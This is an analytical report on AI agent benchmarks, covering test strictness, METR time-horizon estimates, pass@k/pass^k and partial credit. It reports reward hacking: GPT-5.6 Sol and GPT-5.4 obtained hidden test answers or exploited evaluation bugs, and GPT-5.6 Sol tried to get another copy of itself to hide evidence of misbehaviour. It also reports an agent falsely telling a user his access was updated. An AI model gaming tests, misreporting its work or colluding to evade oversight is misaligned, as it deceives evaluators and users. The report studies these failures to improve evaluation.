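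| Change to the tests | Patches re-graded | Verdicts changed | Effect on success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened | 2,186 failures | 61% now pass | Up 6.6 to 12 points |
| Strengthened | 11,041 passes | 20% now fail | Down 14.6 points on average |

Loosening the tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. Strengthening them changed the rank of all 30, and the leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

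Combining the two figures gives a rough corrected score, assuming both studies used much the same submissions. The average submission passed 368 of the 500 tasks. The stronger tests reject 73 of those passes, leaving 295, and the looser tests would turn a median of 45 failures into passes. That makes 340, or 68%, compared with an original score of about 74%. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the average, as they did for one of the web judges, but the original tests still gave the wrong result for more than a hundred patches per submission.

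Both corrections are probably too large. Aggarwal and Hu call their gains an upper bound, since a loosened test also lets through some wrong patches. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The extra tests in *SWE-ABS* were too strict on 53 tasks and had to be corrected by hand. Leaving those tasks out reduces the average drop to 11.2 points.

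The two studies might also disagree about individual tests. One Django task is to change how a database password is passed to another program. The original tests use only text passwords. *SWE-ABS* added a test with a non-text password, and 25 patches that had previously passed failed it. Handling such passwords is good practice, and the human fix does so. But the issue, at least as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention them, so someone looking for overly strict tests could object to the new one. Whether a test is too strict or too weak depends on what a competent developer should infer from the description, and experts can disagree about that.

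False fails could also affect METR's study, because it counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. METR checked 31 such changes across 27 tasks and found that the tests had failed a valid change on only one task. The sample was small and not random, so the true share could easily be higher. Still, maintainers rejected most of the changes that passed the tests, so they would probably also reject many working changes that an overly strict test had failed.

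### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

An evaluator can tell the agent what a strict test requires instead of loosening the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) mostly took this approach when revising the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. One task requires a program that lists installed applications. When an application's name was unreadable, the test expected "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported the folder name, "Sample.app". Once the instructions required removing ".app", all five systems tested on the task solved it. Whenever an engineer corrected an instruction in response to an audit, a second engineer had to write a solution from the new text alone that passed the unchanged tests.

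Of the original 731 tasks, the team repaired 391 and discarded 89, together about two-thirds. In 223 of the repaired tasks, the team mainly corrected technical grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than necessary, so the total doesn't show that two-thirds of the tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense.

On the 642 remaining tasks, the 11 systems tested score between 87.2% and 99.4%. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient, but they wrote almost no new tests for the rest. When *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original version, success rates fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Some of the patches counted as successes in the new scores may therefore still be wrong, and maintainers would probably not accept others that work.

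## Runs that break the task's rules

Most of the disputed patches in coding benchmarks were real attempts at the task, and the dispute was over how accurately the tests graded them. An agent can also pass by breaking the task's rules, for example by finding the expected answer instead of working it out. When METR measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted such runs.

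### What the time horizon measures

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
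2. The agent attempts each task six times, and each run passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the rate is one half, whatever β is. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other.

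The first step is weakest for long tasks. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced this set of tasks, counts 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those.

### How a few long tasks can move the estimate

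In an invented example, an agent makes ten runs at each of four task lengths. It breaks the rules only on the longest tasks.

| Task length | Passed within the rules | Passed by breaking the rules | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Fitting the curve to these 40 runs, weighted equally, gives very different horizons depending on how the evaluator treats the four that broke the rules. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

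| Rule-breaking runs | Overall success rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 67.5% | 7.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Discarded | 75.0% | 18 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Count as successes | 77.5% | about 150 hours | 1.5 hours |

From the top row to the bottom row, the success rate rises by ten points and the 50% horizon grows about 21-fold. The share of lenient successes that the strict rule rejects, f, is 4/31, or 0.13. Rejecting these runs lowers the success rate by 13% but the horizon by 95%.

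This happens because the agent in the bottom row does as well on 16-hour tasks as on 4-hour ones. The fitted curve is almost flat, so it doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task. Each rule-breaking run that the evaluator accepts also raises the horizon by more than the one before. The horizon is about 7 hours with none accepted, 10 with one, 17 with two, 37 with three and 150 with four.

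The 80% horizon hardly changes, because it falls among the shorter tasks, where the agent followed the rules. That is a good reason to report it alongside the 50% horizon. But in a March analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizon of recent models.

Failures on short tasks can also distort the 50% horizon by raising it. If the invented agent had failed four more of the 15-minute runs, its strict horizon would have risen from 7.2 to 8.8 hours, because those failures flatten the curve too. METR saw the same effect in real data when it altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

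Real horizons also depend heavily on a few long tasks. Without the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7.2. METR traced the drop mostly to RE-Bench, a group of only five AI research tasks on which the model had done unusually well. METR had no evidence of cheating on these tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

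### GPT-5.6 Sol under three rules

METR (2026) describes cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to get a better result than solving the task as expected would give. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It didn't publish the rate, so there is no value of f to compare with the earlier cases.

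| Cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the standard figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 6.3 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | about 24 or more |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing samples of tasks and runs from its data and refitting the curve. If a sample contains few failures on long tasks, the curve is almost flat, and the horizon can be unrealistically long.

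METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Two of them are far outside the range its tasks cover, since no task is longer than 30 hours and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The standard figure of 11.3 hours is within that range, but most of its interval falls outside it.

METR instead relied partly on the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. That seems sensible, but it means that the time horizon itself did little to rule out a large jump in ability.

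### What each rule assumes

Counting rule-breaking runs as failures can understate an agent's ability if the agent took a shortcut because it was quicker, on a task it could have completed properly. Strict grading makes more sense when the score is supposed to predict useful work. An employer who asks for a working program and gets a copied answer has not received what they asked for, even if the agent could have written the program.

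Counting a run that breaks the rules as a success assumes that the method doesn't matter. This assumption fits the time horizon particularly badly, because the horizon is expressed in hours of work by people who did the task as intended. If a task takes a person 16 hours and an agent breaks the rules to find the answer in a few minutes, the run is not evidence that the agent can do 16 hours' worth of programming. It may be evidence of another skill that matters to someone studying security risks, but they could measure that skill separately.

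Discarding a run assumes that the agent would have done as well in it as in the remaining runs on similar tasks, even though it gives no credit and no penalty. In the invented example, three of the six remaining 16-hour runs passed, so discarding the other four is much like assuming that two of them would have passed. The result is 18 hours, close to the 17 hours from accepting two of the four.

Agents probably break rules more often on tasks they can't solve, so discarding the runs that break rules is likely to overstate their success rates. It also removes a task from the data entirely if an agent breaks the rules in every run. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, and its curve of success rate against task length most needed data there.

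The strict rule is the best default of the three, but evaluators who use it should also publish the lenient figure, because the ratio between the two shows how much the success rate depends on the reviewers' decisions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the ratio is large enough to conclude that the test failed to measure the model.

Evaluators can also repair the tasks and run the agent again. When METR moved to its current set of 228 tasks, it updated 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. Rerunning the agent on repaired tasks is better than guessing what it would have done, but it takes time, and the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

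Adding longer tasks also helps, because the curve then doesn't have to extend as far beyond the data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, so the need for longer tasks will probably grow. But few people have time to attempt very long tasks, so measuring how long humans take on them will be expensive.

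### GPT-5.4 and the size of the gap

METR added an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, to its chart on April 10, 2026. Smith's article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives the model's time horizon as about 5.7 hours if cheating runs count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. These figures are second-hand, from an AI-generated article that attributes the results to "an observer" and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own.

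If the figures are right, the lenient rule multiplied GPT-5.4's horizon by 2.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 24 or more. The multiplier can grow much faster than the number of rule-breaking runs accepted. In the invented example, accepting two such runs multiplies the horizon by 2.4, and accepting four multiplies it by 21. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore did not necessarily cheat ten times as often as GPT-5.4. The effect also depends on which tasks the agent cheated on and how well it did on the rest. If a model already passes most of the long tasks, a few extra successes are enough to push its horizon beyond the measurable range.

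Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of METR's results for 26 AI systems gives another reason to be cautious with ratios. They estimated how hard each task was for the systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which makes the ratio of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 easier to interpret. The ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on lengths at which there are no tasks.

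The choice of rule may also have changed a ranking. Smith compares GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 12 hours. GPT-5.4 is well behind under the strict rule and one hour ahead under the lenient one. That lead means little, partly because Smith compares GPT-5.4's lenient score with what the article calls the "legitimate" score of Opus 4.6. A fair comparison would score both models leniently. The lead is also small compared with METR's margin of error. In January, before these models came out, METR (2026) warned that its error bars were usually about a factor of two in each direction, and that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% above the previous best.

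Errors in the human times also affect all of these figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which happens to equal the whole effect of the scoring rule on GPT-5.4. Such an error would move all the models together, though, and the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Rule-breaking varies from model to model, so unlike a shared error in the human times, it can distort comparisons and trends.

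### Who decides that a run broke the rules

In customer service, an evaluator can check the agent's actions against a written policy. METR's broader definition covers both using strategies that the task disallows, which reviewers can look up, and exploiting bugs in the environment, which the instructions may not mention. When an agent exploits a bug, a reviewer has to decide what the task's author expected.

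Judging whether a run broke the task's rules is easy when the agent has copied the expected answer, but other cases are harder. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a large file quickly, and the agent uses an existing library that does it in one line. A developer would call this good engineering. If the task's author wanted to test whether the agent could write the sorting method itself, using the library defeats that purpose, but the author should have said so in the task. Failing the run would punish the agent for a badly written task, much as some coding tests reject a working patch because it uses the wrong function name.

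METR thinks the wording of the task and the prompts in the scaffold can both affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate describes the model, scaffold and instructions together. If a prompt tells the agent to get the highest score possible, and the task doesn't mention shortcuts, some of the resulting "cheating" is a reasonable reading of the instructions. Taking a shortcut that the task plainly forbids is much stronger evidence about the agent. An evaluator could run the same tasks with and without an explicit prohibition to see how much of the cheating depends on the instructions. If the prohibition stops most of it, the runs with the prohibition also give a cleaner measurement of ability.

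Who decides how to score these runs also matters. A developer that scores its own model benefits from reading the rules generously, particularly when the scoring of four runs can raise the result from 7 hours to 150. Several of METR's own reviewers check each suspicious run before settling any change to its score. However, a confidentiality agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing the GPT-5.6 Sol post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

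### Runs that nobody flags

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual reading to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then check the flagged runs. This review guards against wrongly labeling a run as cheating, but it can't find cheating in runs that nobody flagged, and those runs still count as successes.

Missing even one or two rule-breaking runs can greatly increase the strict horizon. In the invented example, it is 7.2 hours if the evaluator detects all four of these runs, 10.4 hours if it misses one, and 17 hours if it misses two. The strict figure is therefore a cautious estimate of ability only if the evaluator detects nearly all rule-breaking runs. The intervals don't include this uncertainty because they are computed by resampling the same verdicts, including any that are wrong.

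Detection also depends on what the evaluator can read. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating. OpenAI again gave METR access to raw reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol. This may partly explain the model's record cheating rate, since METR could see more of its reasoning than it could for some other models. An evaluator who compares cheating rates should therefore say how much of each model's reasoning was visible.

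METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so easy to see. It took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, and it credited the company for not training the model's reasoning to look better. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. This makes a low cheating rate hard for evaluators to interpret. The worry is reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

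The most useful extra check would be to read successful runs on long tasks, including those that nothing has flagged, because these runs have the most influence on the horizon. There are 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with six runs at each, so reviewers would have at most 186 runs to read per model, and fewer after excluding failures. They could start with tasks where the agent succeeded much faster than usual, or passed a long task after failing easier ones of the same kind. They might still miss a well-hidden shortcut.

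## Repeated attempts and partial credit

METR gives each agent six runs at a task and fits its curve to the results of all six. Other evaluators check whether the agent succeeds in at least one of several runs, or in all of them. There can be different kinds of repeated attempt, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the evaluator allowed.

### What counts as another attempt

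An agent can retry a step within a single run. For example, it might call a booking tool, get a timeout and call the tool again, with the error message still in the conversation and any earlier changes still in the database. This tests whether the agent can recover from an error, and the run gets one grade at the end. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* argues that graders should accept it when an agent retries a lookup after a temporary error.

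An evaluator can also start a fresh run, in which the agent remembers nothing and the environment returns to its starting state. Fresh runs test how dependable the agent is, and both pass@k and pass^k are based on them. The reset has to be complete. If one run leaves a refund in the database, the agent may pass the next run without doing anything. Microsoft starts new tool processes from the same records for every run and shuts them down afterward, even if the run fails.

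When an agent gets feedback before a new run, its next score depends on how well it uses the feedback and how much the feedback reveals. This applies when a reviewer comments on rejected code, and also in *The Agent's First Day* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks where each checkpoint produces written feedback that the agent can learn from. Such runs aren't independent, so they don't belong in pass@k. To measure learning, an evaluator should test the agent on different tasks that need the same skill, because on the same task the agent may just copy the correction.

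### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes n independent runs at a task and c of them succeed. For any k up to n, the standard estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. Imagine listing every possible group of k runs. The first formula gives the share of groups with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every run succeeded.

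If an agent succeeds in three of four runs (n = 4, c = 3), its single-run success rate is 0.75. For k = 2, the four runs make six pairs. Only one run failed, so every pair contains at least one success, and pass@2 is 1 − 0/6 = 1. Three of the six pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5.

Squaring the observed success rate, instead of using the formula above, overestimates pass^2 on average. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^2 is 0.56. Over many sets of four runs, the formula averages 0.56, while squaring the observed rate averages 0.61, because a lucky set raises the square more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

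A benchmark calculates these figures for each task and then averages them, so the average success rate alone isn't enough to work them out. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs. The first always passes half of the tasks and never passes the others, so its pass@2 and pass^2 are both 50%. The second has a 50% chance of passing each task on every run, so its pass@2 is 75% and its pass^2 is 25%.

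### How much scores vary between runs

Many published scores come from a single run at each task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested how reliable such scores are. They combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

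The lowest and highest of the ten scores for each combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. A three-point improvement measured in one pass through the benchmark may therefore be entirely due to chance. Setting the temperature to 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable, did not reduce the variation. It also lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% on one scaffold.

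Small differences early in a run can change the result. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) about a bug in the web framework Django. One run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, which is plausible, but they tested only one benchmark.

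They also calculated how many passes through the benchmark an evaluator needs in order to detect a real difference between two agents:

passes per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference requires 9 passes per agent and a one-point difference requires 36. That is expensive, and it covers only the variation on the same 500 tasks. A different set of 500 tasks could move the scores further.

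The optimistic and pessimistic measures are much further apart than the single-pass scores:

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

The gap from pass^5 to pass@5 is 37 points for DeepSWE-preview and 27 for Devstral-2. (The paper's summary mentions gaps of up to 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest difference between pass@1 and pass@5, so it leaves out the pessimistic side.)

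Luck still explains less than these gaps might suggest. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving any task on each attempt, its pass^5 would be only 0.5% and its pass@5 would be 88%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

### Business tasks run twenty times

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks. The tasks involve a shop, a hotel booking company, a car insurer and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Like τ-bench, the setup uses simulated customers and a target database, so a run fails if the agent makes an unwanted extra change.

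The table shows five of the models. The last three columns divide the tasks into those each model passed every time, sometimes and never.

| Model | pass@1 | All 20 runs | Some runs | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 70.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
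| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed 231 tasks every time and never passed 147, while Kimi passed 68 every time and never passed 31. GPT-5.4 beats Astra by seven points on a single run, but Astra may be the better choice for a company that can predict which requests Astra handles well. The company could give Astra those requests and send the rest to people. With Kimi, the company would have to check nearly everything.

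An agent can pass a task 20 times in a row without being reliable. If its true success rate is 86%, it will pass all 20 runs about 5% of the time.

The choice of estimator matters a lot at k = 20. Li and colleagues report GPT-5.4's pass^20 as 25.25% in their summary and 30.62% in their detailed results, from the same runs. The first figure is the share of tasks it passed all 20 times (128 of 507), which matches the standard formula. The second comes from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. Li and colleagues chose this method because the standard formula gives zero for any task with one or more failures, so it hardly separates models on hard tasks.

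That is a reasonable concern, but the method used in the detailed results introduces a large bias. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 90%, its true pass^20 is 12%, but this method would give 26% on average. The published column also seems to mix the two methods, since the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly its share of tasks passed all 20 times. The table above uses that share for every model. An evaluator who finds that measure too harsh could report pass^5 from the same 20 runs, where the standard formula works well.

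A high k also magnifies the effect of faults that have nothing to do with the agent. Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed runs. If such errors affected 1% of runs and each task were run 20 times, a perfect agent would fail at least once on 18% of the tasks. The simulated customer also adds noise, because it can phrase its replies differently each time and sometimes makes things up. In an audit of 19,390 of its replies, a pair of LLM judges flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers checked a sample of those flags and agreed with only about half, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. The flagged share varied with the model the customer was replying to, from under 1% to 24%.

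On 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. When Cao and colleagues checked such statements in τ-bench conversations, pass^4 fell much more steeply than the single-run rate. The all-20 figures here would probably also fall if the grader checked these statements.

### When trying again helps

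GPT-5.4 passed 91% of the business tasks at least once in 20 runs. A company might be able to get nearly all its work done by letting the agent try again, but only if someone notices each failure and the failed attempt hasn't made things worse.

Neither condition held reliably. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent ended the conversation normally, had changed something in the system and had received no explicit error from its last tool call. Someone reading the final message would often have no reason to try again. In one run, a newly promoted employee asked for write access to an administration panel. The tool rejected the request because the employee already had read-only access, which the agent should have revoked first. The agent still told him that it had updated his access.

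In 43% of the failed runs, the checker also found a change or record that shouldn't have been there. A second attempt in a real company would start with those errors in place, whereas every run counted in pass@20 started from clean records. Pass@20 therefore shows that a model can sometimes do a task, but it overstates how often retries would succeed in live use.

Retries make more sense when a program can check the work and failed attempts can be thrown away. A developer can let an agent write ten versions of a function in separate copies of a project and keep one that passes the tests, provided the tests are good. A mathematician can do the same with a proof checker.

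### Three runs with deliberate faults

Claw-Eval combines repeated runs with partial credit and recovery from faults. Ye and colleagues tested 14 models, all since replaced by newer ones, with three runs per task. Only nine could process images and so attempt all 300 tasks. On the 199 tasks that every model attempted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 82.9% at least once (pass@3), but Sonnet passed 67.8% in all three runs (pass^3) and Gemini passed 57.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%.

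In Claw-Eval's score, completion has a weight of 0.8 and robustness a weight of 0.2. With the pass mark at 0.75, the completion that an agent needs in order to pass depends on how well it recovers from tool failures. For a run with no safety violation:

| Failed tool types recovered | Completion needed to pass |
|---|---|
| All, or nothing failed | 69% |
| Half | 81% |
| None | 94% |

In a separate test, the team randomly introduced faults into calls to the simulated services, at rates of up to 60%. Of these faults, 35% were messages that the agent had made too many requests, 35% were server errors, and 30% were delays of two to four seconds followed by a normal response. Three models ran the 161 general tasks, which include scheduling, customer records and financial compliance.

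| Model | pass@3, no faults | pass@3, 60% faults | pass^3, no faults | pass^3, 60% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 77.1% | 70.8% | 56.5% |
| GLM 5 Turbo | 73.9% | 75.1% | 57.1% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | – | 55.9% | 31.7% |

Ye and colleagues don't give an exact figure for Gemini's pass@3 under faults but describe pass@3 as largely stable. They conclude that faults mainly damage consistency and hardly affect the best an agent can do. This distinction is useful in practice, because an evaluator who looked only at pass@3 would think the faults barely affected these agents.

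Part of the contrast is arithmetic, though. If faults lower an agent's chance of passing a task from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. Pass@3 is therefore a poor measure of the decline. The scoring formula may also explain some of the fall in pass^3, because every agent gets full marks for robustness when there are no faults. An agent that completes 75% of a task passes without faults, but the same level of completion is not enough if faults occur and it recovers only half of the failed tool types.

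The recovery measure is fairly easy to satisfy. It gives full credit for a tool type as soon as one later call works, even if the agent merely repeated the failed call. At the highest fault rate, about 42% of calls return an error, so at least one of three repeats will work 93% of the time, and an agent that keeps retrying will usually score well. Retrying is useful when a service is briefly unavailable, but UndoBench showed that it can produce duplicate payments when a confirmation gets lost.

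In Claw-Eval, the plain LLM judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system found, or 44%. With so few violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%. The judge had the full conversation, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but not the services' own logs or the final state of the files.

More logs might not have helped the judge much in detecting safety violations. The full system found them by searching the tool calls for forbidden text, and the judge had the same calls. But it didn't apply the rule reliably, and it sometimes justified the agent's violations. Running the rule as a program fixes this and takes very little compute. Missed violations also affect pass^3, because a single one can make two successes out of three count as three.

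### Scoring unfinished work

Under Claw-Eval's formula, an agent can pass with almost a third of the weighted work undone. In one recorded run, an agent advising a professor on a statistics problem earned 0.55 for its clarifying questions, 0.72 for numerical accuracy and 0.77 for overall completion, and passed with a score of 0.82. Most human consultants wouldn't get full marks for advice either, so a pass threshold below 1 is sensible for that kind of task. It is less sensible for updating a set of records, where a completion of 0.77 could leave out the updates the customer needed.

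Most benchmarks with partial credit divide each task into checkpoints. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, defined its partial score as

partial score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × full score,

where the full score is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of five gets 0.4, and the fifth point raises its score to 1. This rewards finishing strongly. Suppose one agent completes 60% of its tasks and does nothing on the rest, while another does 60% of every task and finishes none. Both average 0.6 if the evaluator simply counts points, but under this formula the first gets 0.6 and the second 0.3.

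Newer benchmarks also use checkpoints. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) averages 27 per task. The original OSWorld used pass/fail grading, which worked for short tasks, but on long ones it gave a zero both to an agent that made no progress and to one that missed only a final verification step. The new version compares the final state with every checkpoint, in no fixed order, so an error the agent fully repaired doesn't lower the score.

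Progress that the agent later undid earns nothing either. An evaluator could instead record a progress rate based on the highest share of checkpoints the agent had met at any moment. This would show a developer how far the agent got before something went wrong, but it would also give credit for work that the user never receives.

In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), when a checkpoint fails, any checkpoints that depend on it fail too. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents that work across several sites, marks some items as critical and requires those to pass before it averages the others. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) groups several small checks into each checkpoint and reports three partial measures alongside the success rate: the share of checkpoints completed in full, the average share completed within each checkpoint, and the share of all checks passed.

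An invented example shows how far these rules can disagree about one run. An agent has to set up a new employee in a company's systems, and the task has seven checks in three groups:

- Record: the employee record exists, and it lists the right department.
- Access: the employee has a working email account, a building pass, remote access and a payroll entry.
- Welcome: the agent has sent the employee a welcome message.

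The agent misspells the name in the email account and sends the welcome message to that address. It does everything else correctly. The welcome check looks only for a sent message, so the run passes six of the seven checks. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success only if every check passes | – | 0 |
| *TheAgentCompany*'s partial score | 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.43 |
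| Share of groups completed in full | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Share of checks, with email as a prerequisite for the message | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| Share of checks | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Claw-Eval, no violations or faults | 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 | 0.89, a pass |
| Average share within each group | (2/2 + 3/4 + 1/1) / 3 | 0.92 |

The new employee can't receive email and doesn't know why. Any score above 0.5 would probably annoy a manager, and counting the run as a success seems wrong. For a developer, though, 0.86 fairly describes an agent with one specific fault to fix, and the zero in the first row would not show how close the agent came to succeeding.

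The case for partial credit gets stronger as tasks get longer. An agent that independently passes each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time would complete about 25% of its tasks. If a new version raised the checkpoint rate to 97%, it would complete about 44%, a gain of 19 percentage points from a two-point improvement at each checkpoint. The checkpoint score shows that the agent was already doing most steps correctly, while the success rate shows how often the remaining errors kept it from finishing the task.

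Partial credit can also overstate the ability of an agent that passes mostly easy checks. Finding the right customer record is usually simpler than deciding whether the customer qualifies for a refund, so a benchmark with many easy checks will give high scores to agents that seldom finish the task. The mapping agents in *GISAgentBench* had a similar gap between steps performed and tasks solved. Weighting the checks can help, but people may disagree about how much a working email account should count compared with a building pass.

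A more serious problem is that an unfinished task can be worse than an untouched one. An agent that cancels a customer's flight and then fails to book the replacement has completed half of the steps but left the customer without a flight. Checkpoints that only add points can't account for this harm, or for the extra changes found in 43% of the failed business runs, unless some of the checks look for damage. Claw-Eval's safety multiplier covers forbidden actions but not every partly completed task that causes harm.

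An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by reporting the partial score separately and never letting it turn a failure into a success. *WebArena-Pro* does this by counting a task as a success only when every item passes. Pass@k and pass^k should be calculated from these full successes. Claw-Eval's pass^3 counts tasks on which all three runs scored at least 0.75. It is therefore not comparable with the all-20 figures for the business tasks, where one wrong field in the database fails a run.
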